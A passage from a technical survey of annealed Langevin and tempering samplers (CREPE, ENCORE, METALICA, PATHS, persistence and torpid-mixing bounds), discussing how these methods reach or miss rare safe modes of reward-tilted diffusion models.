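For m = 100 at s = 0.9, the last term is negligible until the running time approaches 10¹⁴. The bound does not cover the final stage, where s = 1 and the sampler runs plain Langevin on the real target. A long final stage would therefore still succeed, but only by doing the work that plain Langevin would have done from the start.

They do find a case where tempering helps. Suppose the start and the target each have one peak, with the energy curving upwards by at least α_ν and α_π respectively. If α_π is less than half of α_ν, so that the target may be much flatter than the start, a gradual schedule improves their convergence bound. With α_ν = 1 and α_π = 0.01, the best schedule starts at s = 0.505 and reaches 1 after about 98 units of time. Tempering clearly beats plain Langevin in short runs, but the advantage disappears in long ones. Because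 a target with one peak has no separate basins, this result doesn't show whether tempering helps a sampler escape an unsafe mode.

Related methods keep the geometric path but correct for its failures. Annealed importance sampling weights each run, and tempering lets runs return to higher temperatures.

### When annealing takes polynomial time

Guo, Tao and Chen (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo for Non-Log-Concave Sampling*, prove a bound that needs no assumption about barriers. They compare the sampler with an imaginary one that has an extra velocity v, chosen so that its samples follow the path exactly. The real sampler lacks v and lags behind. A standard result for random processes, Girsanov's theorem, gives the KL divergence between the two sets of trajectories as a quarter of the average of |v|², added up over the run. Stretching the run to length t divides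 v by t, so

KL(π ‖ output) ≤ A/(4t),

where A, the action, is the total of the average |v|² when the path takes one unit of time. This form of the KL divergence is sensitive to missing modes, and the total variation distance is at most the square root of half of it. For the discrete algorithm, the number of steps in the bound grows as A² and as the inverse sixth power of the total variation error, so halving the error multiplies it by 64.

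Guo and colleagues work out the action for a target made of several Gaussians of equal width whose centres all lie at a distance r from the origin. Their path multiplies the target by a Gaussian centred at the origin, which starts very narrow and widens until it has no effect. The action grows only polynomially in r and the dimension, although the log-Sobolev constant of the target can be exponential in r². They also ran the method on six such Gaussians in two dimensions, with r between 2 and 30, and the number of steps grew roughly as a power of r.

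This is consistent with Chehab and colleagues' result, because the two cases place the starting Gaussian differently. When all the centres are equally far from it, the Gaussian factor shrinks every mode by the same amount, so each mode keeps its correct share of the probability as the modes move apart. In the failing example, the starting Gaussian sits on one of the two modes. Guo and colleagues' inequality still holds there, but the action is very large because the path has to carry half of the probability across a nearly empty gap late in the run, and the fewer samples there are in the gap, the faster they have to move.

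A less extreme imbalance can also leave most runs stuck in the unsafe mode. Suppose the target has two equal modes of variance 1 on opposite sides of the origin, an unsafe one at distance 4 and a safe one at distance 6. When the multiplying Gaussian also has variance 1, the modes are already seven standard deviations apart, and the safe one holds only 0.7% of the probability. Most runs are stuck in the unsafe mode by then, although the safe mode holds half the probability in the final target. A developer would have to know where the modes are to centre the Gaussian properly.

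The noising path avoids this difficulty. For a mixture of Gaussians of equal variance σ² in d dimensions, with starting noise of variance 2S, Guo and colleagues bound the action by (Sd/2) log(1 + 2S/σ²), which doesn't depend on the number, positions or weights of the modes. With d = 100, σ² = 1 and starting noise of variance 10,000, the bound is 2.3 million, so a run of about 29 million units of time comes within 0.1 of the target in total variation. That is a long run, but its length doesn't depend on the height of the barriers. The starting noise must still be large enough to merge the modes, since otherwise drawing the starting point is as hard as the original problem. Cheng and colleagues' exponential lower bound for annealed Langevin sampling applies when the noise is too small.

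### Removing the dependence on dimension

Baldassari, Garnier and colleagues (2026), in *Dimension-Free Multimodal Sampling via Preconditioned Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, go further and give conditions under which the running time on the noising path doesn't grow with dimension at all. They allow different amounts of starting noise c_j and different sampler speeds g_j in each coordinate j. For a mixture in which component i has share w_i and variance v_ij in coordinate j, a running time of K/ε brings the KL divergence down to ε, where

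K = (1/16) Σ_i w_i Σ_j (c_j/g_j) log(1 + c_j/v_ij).

If c_j and g_j are the same in every coordinate, each new coordinate adds to K. If c_j shrinks fast enough compared with g_j and v_ij, K stays finite in any number of dimensions. In a test with two modes ten units apart and equal noise in every coordinate, the sampler needed more than 20,000 steps when there were more than ten dimensions. When the noise shrank from one coordinate to the next, the number of steps didn't visibly increase with dimension.

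"Dimension-free" here applies only to targets that are ever finer approximations of one object, such as a curve described in more and more detail, and whose later coordinates matter less and less. The result doesn't apply to the 100-dimensional mixture on which Langevin sampling failed for Cheng and colleagues, because every coordinate of that mixture matters equally.

The theorem also assumes that the sampler starts with an exact draw from the noised target, which can hide the hardest part of the problem. In one of Baldassari and colleagues' experiments, the modes are still about seven standard deviations apart after noising, so the right share of runs must start in each mode. They deliberately started with shares of 10% and 90% instead of the correct 75% and 25%. Their error bound then includes the KL divergence between the two sets of shares, about 1.2 nats, which a longer run doesn't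 reduce. This term doesn't grow with dimension, which is what they set out to show, but a developer worried about an unsafe mode needs it to be small.

| Result | Path | Start | Gradients | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chehab and colleagues, two modes | Geometric, from a Gaussian on one mode | Exact | Exact | Exponential in m² |
| Chehab and colleagues, one peak | Geometric, from a Gaussian away from the peak | Exact | Exact | Exponential in m² until s is close to 1 |
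| Guo and colleagues, equal-width modes | Target times a widening Gaussian, with all modes equally far from its centre | Easy to draw | Exact | Polynomial |
| Baldassari and colleagues | Noising, with less noise in later coordinates | Exact draw from the noised target | Exact, with a separate analysis of errors | Independent of dimension |

For a reward-tilted diffusion model, the geometric path has tractable gradients but can distort how much probability each mode holds. The noising path preserves these proportions, but its gradient is usually intractable.

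### Annealing with a pretrained diffusion model

Parulekar and colleagues use a compromise. They add noise to the base model but leave the reward as it is, which gives the path p_t(x) exp(λr(x)), where p_t is the base model at noise level t. Its gradient is the learned score plus λ∇r, and both are available. The sampler first draws from a standard Gaussian tilted by the reward, which is easy if the reward is concave. It then lowers the noise level slowly, taking Langevin steps along the way. (They treat the reward as evidence from a noisy measurement, so that the tilted distribution is a posterior. The mathematics is the same.)

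They prove that in polynomial time the output comes close in KL divergence to p_τ(x) exp(λr(x)), where τ is a small amount of remaining noise. The result requires a smooth, concave reward, which rules out pass/fail checks and rewards with several separate peaks. They can't follow the path to zero noise because the tilted distribution can change abruptly near the end. The blurred distribution may give a high-reward region a small probability at one noise level and almost none at a slightly lower one. A large reward turns that small probability into a substantial mode, which disappears at the lower noise level.

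For the true target, they guarantee only a small Fisher divergence,

E_ρ[|∇log ρ − ∇log π|²],

where ρ is the sampler's distribution. This compares the slopes of the two log densities at the places where ρ puts its samples. Multiplying a well-separated mode by a constant leaves the slope of its log density unchanged, so the Fisher divergence barely registers how much probability each mode holds.

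Parulekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two Gaussian modes, one at the origin and one shifted by the same amount a in both coordinates. The base model weights them equally, and the reward −y²/(2b) penalises the second coordinate, y. With a = 20, b = 31 and λ = 1, the true target gives the shifted mode about 0.2% of the probability. A distribution that gives it 50% has nearly the same slopes, and the Fisher divergence between the two is below 10⁻¹⁰. If the shifted mode is unsafe, a sampler could therefore meet the Fisher guarantee almost perfectly and still be unsafe half the time.

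The KL guarantee controls the shares, but only those of the blurred target. In one of their demonstrations, the base model consists of several vertical bars, two with a gap at the height the reward favours. The true target gives these two bars very little probability, but blurring partly fills the gaps. The sampler found every bar and gave the two with gaps a lower share than the rest. If the difference between a safe and an unsafe output is as fine as the remaining noise, the blurred target may not separate them. Getting close in the Fisher sense can also take a very long time. The error bound falls as κ^(−3/32), where κ is the factor by which they slow the schedule, so halving the bound requires a schedule about 1,600 times slower.

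Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, give a total variation guarantee, which would bound the unsafe mass directly. They draw an output from the diffusion model and then strengthen the evidence in stages, running Langevin steps after each increase, which resembles raising λ gradually from zero. The guarantee holds only if either the base model has a single peak or a second, fairly precise measurement confines the search to a region where the density is nearly single-peaked. In the second case, the extra measurement determines the mode before annealing begins.

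Their analysis also shows why annealing tolerates errors in the learned score. A network learns the score accurately only where the training data lie. Consider a standard Gaussian base and a measurement of the output with noise of variance 0.01. Averaged over possible measurements, plain Langevin samples have variance 1 at the start and end, but it drops to about 0.5 in between. In high dimensions, such samples lie where training data almost never occur, so the score there may be badly wrong. Annealing adds the evidence in small steps, which keeps the samples near the data throughout. Xun and colleagues then need only a bound on the average fourth power of the score error, whereas plain Langevin requires large errors to be exponentially rare.

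The tests used 1,000 photographs of faces, and the tasks were filling in missing pixels, sharpening blurred images and increasing resolution. The method refined the output of an existing method, Diffusion Posterior Sampling. More annealing brought the results closer to the true photographs but made the set of images as a whole less realistic by a standard measure. With small enough steps, the method beat Diffusion Posterior Sampling on both measures when filling in missing pixels. These tests measure how faithfully the method reconstructs an image from a starting point that is already roughly right, so they give no evidence about moving from an unsafe mode to a safe one.

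## Running a sampler at several temperatures at once

Annealing only lowers the temperature, so a run that cools inside the unsafe mode can't return to the temperatures at which it could have left. Tempering keeps those temperatures available throughout the run. In the double well without a reward, a sampler takes about 2.2 billion units of time to leave the unsafe well at T = 0.0125, but about 50 at T = 0.1. A state that can warm up to 0.1, cross to the other well, and cool down again avoids most of that wait.

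### Parallel and simulated tempering

Parallel tempering, also known as replica exchange, runs one chain at each of several temperatures, the lowest being T = 1. *Improved Bound for Mixing Time of Parallel Tempering* (Lee and Shen, 2023) describes it roughly as follows.

1. Give each chain its own starting state.
2. Update every chain at its own temperature, for example with a Langevin step and an accept/reject test.
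3. Propose that two chains at neighbouring temperatures exchange their states.
4. Accept the exchange with the probability below, or else leave both states where they are.
5. Record the state at T = 1 and go back to step 2.

Let x_c be the state at the colder temperature T_c and x_h the state at the hotter one, T_h. The acceptance probability is

min(1, exp[(1/T_c − 1/T_h)(U(x_c) − U(x_h))]).

If the ladder tempers only the reward, the log p terms cancel, and λr(x_h) − λr(x_c) replaces the energy difference. With temperatures of 1 and 2, if the hot state's scaled reward λr is 5 units lower than the cold state's, the exponent is (1 − ½) × (−5) = −2.5, and the sampler accepts the swap about 8% of the time. If the hot state's reward is higher, the sampler always accepts.

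Accepting some bad swaps keeps the mode shares correct. In the earlier two-mode example with q = 0.1 and λΔ = 5, the unsafe mass is 5.7% at T = 1 and 42% at T = 2. At equilibrium, 3.3% of swap attempts replace an unsafe state in the cold chain with a safe one, and another 3.3% do the reverse, so the cold chain stays 5.7% unsafe. A sampler that refused every bad swap would only search for high rewards, which is worse if the reward is wrong.

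Simulated tempering keeps a single state and a current temperature. After each ordinary update at that temperature, the sampler draws a new temperature T_k with probability proportional to c_k exp(−U(x)/T_k), where the developer chooses the weights c_k. Only states at T = 1 count as samples.

The time spent at each temperature is proportional to c_k Z_k, where Z_k is the normalising constant at that temperature. *Conditions for Rapid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering on Multimodal Distributions* (Woodard, Schmidler and Huber, 2009) analyses the version with equal time at every level, which requires c_k = 1/Z_k. Setting every c_k to 1 avoids computing the constants, but the sampler can then spend nearly the whole run at high temperatures. For a single Gaussian well in 100 dimensions, it would spend about 10¹⁵ times as long at T = 2 as at T = 1. Parallel tempering is often easier to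 use because the constants cancel, although it has to update a chain at every level.

### How many temperatures, and how often to swap

Neighbouring temperatures must be close enough for their chains to visit states of similar energy, or the sampler will reject almost every swap. A common choice is a geometric ladder such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Adding levels makes each swap more likely to be accepted but lengthens the path from the hottest level to the coldest. *Parallel Tempering on Optimized Paths* (2021) describes the usual measure of success, the rate of round trips, and counts a round trip as a new state's journey from the hottest level to the target and back.

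The order of swaps affects this rate. A sampler can alternate between two sets of pairs, trying levels (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on in one round and (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on in the next, or it can pick one of the two sets at random each round. With random choice, states wander up and down the ladder, and *Non-Reversible Parallel Tempering* (2019) proves that the round-trip rate falls to zero as the number of levels grows. With alternation, a state that has just moved down gets another chance to move down in the next round, and the rate approaches a positive constant.

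Yu, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, give the rate under alternation as

1 / (2 + 2 Σ r/(1 − r)),

where r is the rejection rate for a pair of neighbouring levels and the sum runs over all pairs. As levels are added, the rejection rates themselves add up to a fixed number Λ, the global communication barrier. The table works this out for Λ = 5 with equal rejection rates, treating their sum as exactly 5.

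| Neighbouring pairs | Swaps accepted | Rounds per round trip | Pairs × rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 62 | 372 |
| 10 | 50% | 22 | 220 |
| 20 | 75% | 15.3 | 307 |
| 40 | 88% | 13.4 | 537 |

The total work is lowest near 2Λ pairs, which Yu and colleagues also recommend. For samplers with only a few chains, *Non-convex Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2023) repeats the older advice to aim for 20–40% acceptance and avoid frequent swaps. The formula assumes that each chain's energy changes enough between attempts to make successive attempts independent. If swaps come too often, two chains may swap the same states back and forth.

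*Non-Reversible Parallel Tempering* also finds, under simplifying assumptions, that Λ grows only as the square root of the dimension and depends little on the number of modes. But Λ measures movement between temperature levels, so the swaps can appear to work well even if no chain has found the safe mode.

### Tempering the reward or the whole density

With reward tempering, the hottest level approaches the base model, so a safe mode that the base model almost never produces stays hard to find. Suppose q is one in a million and λΔ = 20. The safe share is 99.8% in the target, but 2.2% at T = 2, 0.015% at T = 4 and 0.0012% at T = 8. Even if the hottest chain, at T = 8, mixed perfectly, it would need about 80,000 independent draws to find the safe mode once. A chain at T = 2 would need only about 46, but it may not move freely between the modes.

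Reward tempering also leaves the base model's own barriers in place. If p has an almost empty gap between two clusters of outputs, the gap remains at every reward temperature. A diffusion model can get around this by supplying fresh draws from p for the hottest level. Another option is to run the chains over the model's starting noise, whose base distribution is a single Gaussian.

Density tempering flattens the gaps in p as well. But each swap then requires the difference in log p between two outputs, which a diffusion model usually doesn't provide. A narrow safe mode can also have almost no probability at high temperatures, which can make tempering exponentially slow.

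### Conditions for rapid mixing

Woodard and colleagues identify when tempering works by dividing the space into J pieces, usually one for each mode. Their bound for parallel tempering with N + 1 levels is

gap ≥ [γ^(J+3) δ² / (2¹² (N + 1)⁴ J³)] · G_hot · G_within.

The four quantities that depend on the target are:

- G_within, the smallest spectral gap of any chain when it has to stay inside one piece;
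- G_hot, the spectral gap for movement of the hottest chain between pieces;
- δ, the smallest overlap between neighbouring levels within a piece, as a share of that piece's probability;
- γ, which is small if some piece has much less probability at a hot level than at a colder one.

With a fixed number of pieces, tempering mixes rapidly if the number of levels grows at most polynomially with the problem size and none of the four quantities shrinks faster than polynomially. If the pieces are mirror images of each other, γ equals 1 and the other three conditions are enough, but they aren't enough in general.

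One of their examples has two Gaussian modes of variance 1 in M dimensions, centred at (b, …, b) and (−b, …, −b). An ordinary Metropolis chain with small steps mixes torpidly. Parallel tempering mixes rapidly with M + 1 temperatures in geometric progression from 1 to M. At T = M, each mode has a standard deviation of √M and the centres are 2b√M apart. The modes are therefore 2b standard deviations apart for any M, so the hottest chain can cross between them.

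The result extends to modes of unequal probability if the ladder also includes M evenly spaced inverse temperatures. Heating brings the two modes' shares of the probability closer to one half, so γ is at least ½. The argument also covers a rare unsafe mode, but it depends on the modes having the same width.

The bound also applies to a ladder that tempers only the reward. In the one-in-a-million example with a top temperature of 8, γ is about 0.000012, and γ^(J+3) is about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. Lee and Shen improve the bound by replacing the exponent J + 3 with one that grows only logarithmically with the number of levels. That helps when there are many modes, but a very small γ remains a problem.

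These bounds describe how the running time scales but are poor estimates of the time itself. With two symmetric modes, eleven levels and an overlap of one half, the factor multiplying G_hot and G_within is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Son (2026), in *Rapid Convergence of Tempering Chains to Multimodal Gibbs Measures*, proves a result for energies that aren't mixtures of simple pieces. The developer doesn't need to know where the wells are. The theorem covers an energy on a periodic box of fixed dimension, under these assumptions:

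- The energy is smooth, has exactly two local minima, and has no flat critical points.
- A single lowest pass connects the two wells, and the energy falls in only one direction there.
- Each well holds at least a fixed share of the probability at every temperature on the ladder.

Each chain takes random steps with an accept/reject test, and at low temperatures its step size is proportional to the square of its temperature. The inverse temperatures are evenly spaced, and the number of levels is proportional to 1/T, where T is the lowest temperature. Son proves that the spectral gap is at least a constant times T¹¹ for parallel tempering and a constant times T¹² for simulated tempering. The gap for Langevin sampling shrinks exponentially in 1/T.

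Halving T therefore raises the upper bound on parallel tempering's relaxation time by a factor of about 2,000. In the double well, the Langevin escape time grows by a factor of about 150 when T falls from 0.05 to 0.025, then by about 22,000 when T is halved again. So the guarantee for parallel tempering improves on Langevin dynamics only at low temperatures, though parallel tempering may perform much better than its bound.

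The constant also gets worse when one well holds little probability. It contains the factor exp(−C/s), where s is the smaller of the two wells' shares of the probability and C is a positive number that Son doesn't calculate. This factor is exp(−10C) if the unsafe well holds 10% and exp(−100C) if it holds 1%. So the guarantee is weakest for the targets a developer would want, in which the unsafe mode has very little probability.

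### Tempering the starting noise of an image generator

PATHS, a method from Oh and colleagues, applies parallel tempering to the starting noise of FLUX.1-schnell, a fast text-to-image model. A chain at temperature T targets a Gaussian times exp(λr/T), where r scores the network's estimate of the finished image.

PATHS runs four chains at different temperatures, using 1, 2, 4 and 8 for layout prompts and 1, 4, 16 and 64 for counting prompts. Each chain takes 125 steps, and PATHS proposes swaps between neighbouring chains every five steps. It then selects 20 noise samples from the coldest chain and passes them to a particle method, which denoises them in 25 steps while copying promising images and dropping poor ones. The chains and the particle method each use 500 reward evaluations, for a total of 1,000.

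Each neighbouring pair gets only 12 or 13 chances to swap, so the experiment tests whether tempering finds better starting points on a small budget. It doesn't show that the chains reach the correct mode shares.

The comparison includes untempered chains, the best of four independent chains, and two particle methods (TDS and DAS) that start from ordinary noise and therefore often miss rare high-reward images. All use the same number of reward evaluations.

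| Measure | TDS | DAS | Untempered chains | Best of four | PATHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting error, 25 or more objects (lower is better) | 3.25 | 3.11 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 1.73 |
| Counting error, fewer than 25 objects | 1.31 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Layout match, four objects (higher is better) | 0.287 | 0.265 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.274 |
| Layout match, up to three objects | 0.390 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.411 | 0.428 |
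| Image preference score, four objects (higher is better) | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| Image preference score, up to three objects | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

PATHS did best on the hard counting prompts, but untempered chains had the lowest error on the easy ones. This is probably because three of the four tempered chains use their evaluations on distributions other than the target, which is wasteful when an ordinary chain can already find a good mode. On layouts with four objects, TDS matched the requested boxes slightly better than PATHS, but PATHS scored much higher on image preference.

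Each figure averages only 20 to 30 images, and the same automatic counter that guided the search also measured the counting error. On the hard counting prompts, PATHS also scored higher on a separate measure of how well the image matched the prompt, at 0.657 against 0.608 for the best of four. The results support using tempering on difficult reward landscapes, but the rewards measure object counts and layouts, so the experiments don't test it on harmful outputs.

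### CREPE: swapping between noise levels

*CREPE* (He, Jeha and colleagues, 2025) builds the ladder from noise levels instead of temperatures. The bottom level holds a finished output, the top holds pure noise, and those between hold partly denoised states. To swap two neighbours, CREPE adds noise to the cleaner state and denoises the noisier one. It then accepts or rejects both moves together, using a ratio that accounts for the reward and for the probability of each move.

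The top level receives a fresh draw of noise at every iteration. A run can therefore leave an unsafe mode when a new state moves down through the noise levels, without any state having to cross the gap between finished outputs. CREPE produces samples one after another from a single long chain, whereas particle methods produce a batch at once. Both use about the same number of network evaluations for the same number of samples and noise levels.

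CREPE's long chain needs time to settle. He et al. compared CREPE with a particle method on generating images of a requested class, and scored both on a standard measure of realism where lower is better. The particle method did better with eight images (1.85 against 1.92), but CREPE did better with 512 (1.79 against 1.96).

Users can also add a new requirement while CREPE is running. In a maze, CREPE joined short movement segments into a long route by rewarding segments whose ends met. After 100,000 iterations, He and colleagues added a point that the route had to pass through, and the routes did so within about 1,000 more iterations. Such runs take far more computation than a robot policy with ten denoising steps per call can use, so CREPE is better suited to planning in advance.

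Errors can also accumulate over repeated swaps. On the largest of three small protein fragments, CREPE covered the range of molecular shapes better than the particle methods did, but its energy error was 0.40, compared with 0.09 for the best particle method. He et al. suspect that the chain amplified errors in the pretrained model. When generating text with a chosen sentiment, CREPE was generally more fluent than the particle method, but its sentiment accuracy dropped in one setting.

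### METALICA: pushing the chain out of familiar modes

*METALICA* (Omidi, Gsponer and colleagues, 2026) adds a growing penalty to a CREPE chain. The user first chooses a quantity that separates the modes of interest, such as how much of a protein is still folded. METALICA runs the chain for a while, adds a small penalty around the values the chain has visited, and continues from the same states. As the penalty builds up, the chain moves on to rarer values. Finally, METALICA reweights all the samples to remove the effect of the penalty.

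Each new penalty is smaller where the total penalty is already large, so the landscape never becomes completely flat. With their setting of 10, the penalty eventually cancels 90% of the difference in log probability between two modes. A mode that is ten million times rarer than another would end up only about five times rarer.

In a test on BioEmu, a diffusion model of protein shapes, METALICA produced about 680 unfolded structures of a very stable protein in 6,000 draws. Ordinary sampling produced one in 20,000 draws, and a particle method with the same kind of penalty produced none in 6,000.

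After reweighting, METALICA estimates that the folded state is about 600,000 times as likely as the unfolded one. At that ratio, 20,000 ordinary draws would have only about a 3% chance of containing an unfolded structure, so the estimate may be too extreme. The many unfolded samples are stronger evidence that the method can find a rare mode than that it can measure the mode's probability accurately.

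A developer could use the same approach to search for rare unsafe outputs if it had a quantity that separated them from safe ones. The penalty pushes the chain out of safe modes as well as unsafe ones, so the raw samples aren't suitable as a policy's outputs.

### ENCORE: making the swaps exact

CREPE assumes that denoising is the exact reverse of adding noise. With a finite number of steps or an imperfect network, this is only approximately true, and running the chain longer doesn't remove the resulting bias. Yu and colleagues' method, ENCORE, avoids the assumption by storing the whole denoising path that led to each state. To move a state up a level, it deletes the last step of the path instead of adding new noise. The terms that CREPE has to approximate then cancel exactly.

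Yu and colleagues prove that the chain keeps the correct target whatever guidance it uses, though poor guidance leads to more rejected swaps. They tested this on a one-dimensional target with six modes by changing the noise in the denoising steps and recalculating the correct target. ENCORE's error was 0.015 and CREPE's was 0.650, measured by how far probability would have to move to correct the samples. CREPE gave the modes substantially wrong shares of the probability, and this kind of error could misstate the probability of unsafe modes. METALICA relies on CREPE's swaps, so the same problem could affect it.

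Because ENCORE stores paths, it needs more memory than CREPE, on the order of N² states for N levels compared with N, though it can often use fewer levels. It also works with image generators that take only a few large steps and have no matching procedure for adding noise. On one such generator, its rewards were comparable to a particle method's, and its diversity score was higher (3.28 versus 1.47).

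ENCORE can also use a pass/fail check, which ordinary guidance cannot use because its gradient is zero. If the reward enters only at the last level and there is no guidance, every swap above that level succeeds. The bottom level then receives new outputs from the base model and accepts each with probability min(1, exp(λ(r_new − r_current))). A chain in the unsafe mode accepts the first safe output it receives if the reward correctly scores that output higher. If a base-model output is safe with probability q, this takes 1/q proposals on average, however high the barrier between the modes. That is ten proposals when q = 0.1 and a million when q is one in a million. Guidance that steers more states towards the safe mode can reduce this number, and the swaps correct for the guidance's errors.

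## Distributions on which tempering fails

Tempering relies on the hot chains to find the safe mode and pass samples from it to the colder chains. They can do so only if the safe mode keeps a reasonable share of the probability at high temperature. A mode that is narrower than the others can lose almost all of its share as the temperature rises.

### A narrow safe mode in 20 dimensions

Suppose the target has two well-separated Gaussian modes in 20 dimensions, each with half the probability, and the safe one is half as wide as the unsafe one in every direction. Its volume is then 1/2²⁰ of the unsafe mode's, or about a millionth, so its peak has to be 2²⁰ times as high to hold the same probability. Density temperature 2 takes the square root of the target density, which reduces the ratio of the peak heights to 2¹⁰ and leaves the ratio of the volumes unchanged. The safe mode's probability relative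 to the unsafe mode's is the product of the two ratios:

2¹⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ = 1/1,024.

In d dimensions, with β = 1/T, the earlier formula for density temperature gives the general ratio for two modes of equal probability:

safe share / unsafe share = (s_safe/s_unsafe)^(d(1 − β)),

where s is a mode's width. Tawn, Roberts and Rosenthal (2018), in *Weight-Preserving Simulated Tempering*, use it to explain why tempering gets exponentially harder as the dimension grows. The table shows how often a perfect sampler at each temperature would draw from a safe mode half as wide as the unsafe one.

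| Density temperature | 20 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 1.25 | 1 in 17 | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,025 | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 4 × 10²² |

If every chain starts in the unsafe mode, the cold chain can reach the safe mode only after a hot chain finds it. Hot chains rarely find a safe state, but when they do, its low energy lets it move down the temperature ladder easily. The chains may also need a temperature far above 2 to cross between the modes at all, and the safe mode is even rarer at such temperatures.

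A run that starts in the safe mode gets stuck too. At equilibrium, swaps change the cold state from safe to unsafe as often as from unsafe to safe, so if changes in one direction are rare, changes in the other are too. The share of unsafe outputs in a run of ordinary length then depends on where the run started, even though unsafe outputs have half the probability under the target distribution.

In high dimensions, tempering can fail even when the modes differ only slightly in width. With 10,000 dimensions and a safe mode only 1% narrower than the unsafe one, the ratio at T = 2 is about 10⁻²². The problem also affects methods without a temperature ladder. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012) describes a sampler that heats and cools within a single trajectory, but this sampler also moves poorly between a tall, narrow mode and a low, broad one of equal probability.

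### Persistence and torpid mixing

Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering*, call the property that matters here persistence. For a region A, such as the basin of one mode, it is

γ(A, β) = min(1, π_β(A)/π(A)),

where π_β is the target raised to the power β and normalised. In the 20-dimensional example, the safe mode's persistence at T = 2 is about 0.002. They also show that

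π_β(A)/π(A) = E_A[π(x)^(β−1)] / E[π(x)^(β−1)],

where the upper average is over the part of the target inside A and the lower one is over the whole target. Since β − 1 is negative, points of high density count for little, so a tall, narrow peak has low persistence. A developer who can evaluate the density could estimate persistence from ordinary samples, but only for modes that the samples already include.

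Their result also uses conductance, which measures how readily a chain at one temperature steps between A and the rest of the space. They prove that parallel and simulated tempering mix torpidly if there are a region A and two inverse temperatures β* < β** for which three conditions hold as the problem grows:

- From β** to 1, the conductance of A shrinks exponentially, so the colder chains can't cross.
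- From β* up to β**, the persistence of A shrinks exponentially, so the hotter chains almost never visit A.
- Either the ladder can't go below β*, or levels on opposite sides of that range overlap exponentially little, so the ladder can't skip it.

Adding or moving temperatures doesn't help. Woodard and colleagues prove that two Gaussians of unequal width, centred at (1, …, 1) and (−1, …, −1), meet these conditions with β** = ½ and β* = 0.

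They also show that the spectral gap of parallel tempering is at most 12 times the largest value of persistence times conductance at any temperature. Suppose chains below T = 2 practically never cross in the half-width example. Conductance is at most 2, so the gap is at most 0.047 in 20 dimensions and 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ in 100. The bound in 20 dimensions allows fairly quick mixing, but the bound in 100 means the run needs at least about 10¹³ steps.

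The usual checks on a tempering run can miss this failure. In a ten-dimensional test by Tawn and colleagues, 80% of the probability was in a mode of standard deviation 1 and 20% in a mode of standard deviation 3. They ran simulated tempering at seven temperatures from 1 to about 930, with perfect mixing inside each mode. The sampler accepted 17–23% of its proposed temperature changes, close to the recommended rate, yet it never left the wide mode. At the second temperature, about 3.1, the narrow mode has only 1/1,100 of the wide mode's probability. If the wide mode were the unsafe one, every output of the run would be unsafe, even though 80% of the target's probability is safe.

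### A phase transition that defeats every ladder

Bhatnagar and Randall (2015), in *Simulated Tempering and Swapping on Mean-Field Models*, prove a similar failure for the three-state mean-field Potts model, a standard model in physics. Each of its n sites is red, green or blue, and a colouring has probability proportional to exp(βH), where H is the number of pairs of sites with the same colour. "Mean-field" means that every pair counts, however far apart the sites are.

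The exponential gives more weight to colourings dominated by one colour, but there are far more balanced colourings than lopsided ones. The two effects cancel at the critical inverse temperature, β = 4 log 2/n. The distribution then has a disordered cluster, in which each colour covers about a third of the sites, and three ordered clusters, in which one colour covers two thirds and the others a sixth each. To move from the disordered cluster to an ordered one, a chain that recolours one site at a time must pass through colourings in which the leading colour covers half the sites. These are about exp(−0.0011n) times as likely as the disordered ones, which is 1 in 80,000 for 10,000 sites and 1 in 10⁴⁹ for 100,000.

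Heating weakens the preference for a single colour but doesn't change the number of colourings of each kind. With 1,000 sites at twice the critical temperature, colourings in which one colour covers at least half the sites have a total probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The hot chains therefore stay in the disordered cluster. At temperatures low enough for the ordered clusters to have substantial probability, the nearly empty gap separates them from the disordered cluster. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, in which two phases coexist at the critical temperature and neither turns gradually into the other. Bhatnagar and Randall prove that tempering down to the critical temperature takes exponential time for any choice of polynomially many temperatures. Woodard and colleagues show that low persistence also explains this result.

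Tempering works on the two-colour version, the Ising model, because the two ordered clusters move towards each other as the temperature rises and eventually merge. The number of temperature levels still has to grow with n, because with a fixed number, neighbouring levels stop overlapping and mixing becomes torpid.

*Simulated Tempering Method in the Infinite Switch Limit with Adaptive Weight Learning* (Martinsson, Lu and colleagues, 2018) relates the difficulty to the density of states Ω(E), the volume of states at energy E. A chain at temperature T visits energy E with probability proportional to Ω(E)exp(−E/T). The log of this probability is log Ω(E) plus a straight line in E, and changing T changes only the line's slope. If log Ω(E) has a dip that curves upwards, adding a straight line cannot remove it, so the energies in the dip stay rare at every temperature.

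Tempering can be exponentially slower than an ordinary chain at a single temperature. Bhatnagar and Randall show this just below the critical temperature, for a chain restricted to colourings with at least as many red sites as green and at least as many green as blue. Only one ordered cluster remains under this restriction, and it holds nearly all the probability at that temperature. An ordinary chain that starts in the disordered cluster has only a small barrier to cross. A tempering chain in that cluster spends nearly all its time at higher temperatures, where the barrier is larger, and rarely reaches the temperature at which escape is easiest. For 100,000 sites at 4% below the critical temperature, their formulas give an exponential factor of about 7,500 for the ordinary chain and 10⁴⁹ for tempering.

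Both times still grow exponentially with n. Without the restriction, the ordinary chain would also have to cross between the three ordered clusters, so the theorem doesn't show that tempering is worse on the full model.

### Paths that preserve each mode's share

Choosing a better temperature ladder isn't enough in general. *Sampling from multimodal distributions with warm starts* (Lee and Santana-Gijzen, 2025) cites a proof that any algorithm that can only evaluate the target's density and gradient needs exponentially many evaluations for a family of distributions close to mixtures of two Gaussians of unequal width. A remedy therefore has to use information beyond these evaluations.

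Tawn and colleagues use the locations of the modes. Instead of π(x)^β, each level samples from

π(x)^β π(μ)^(1−β),

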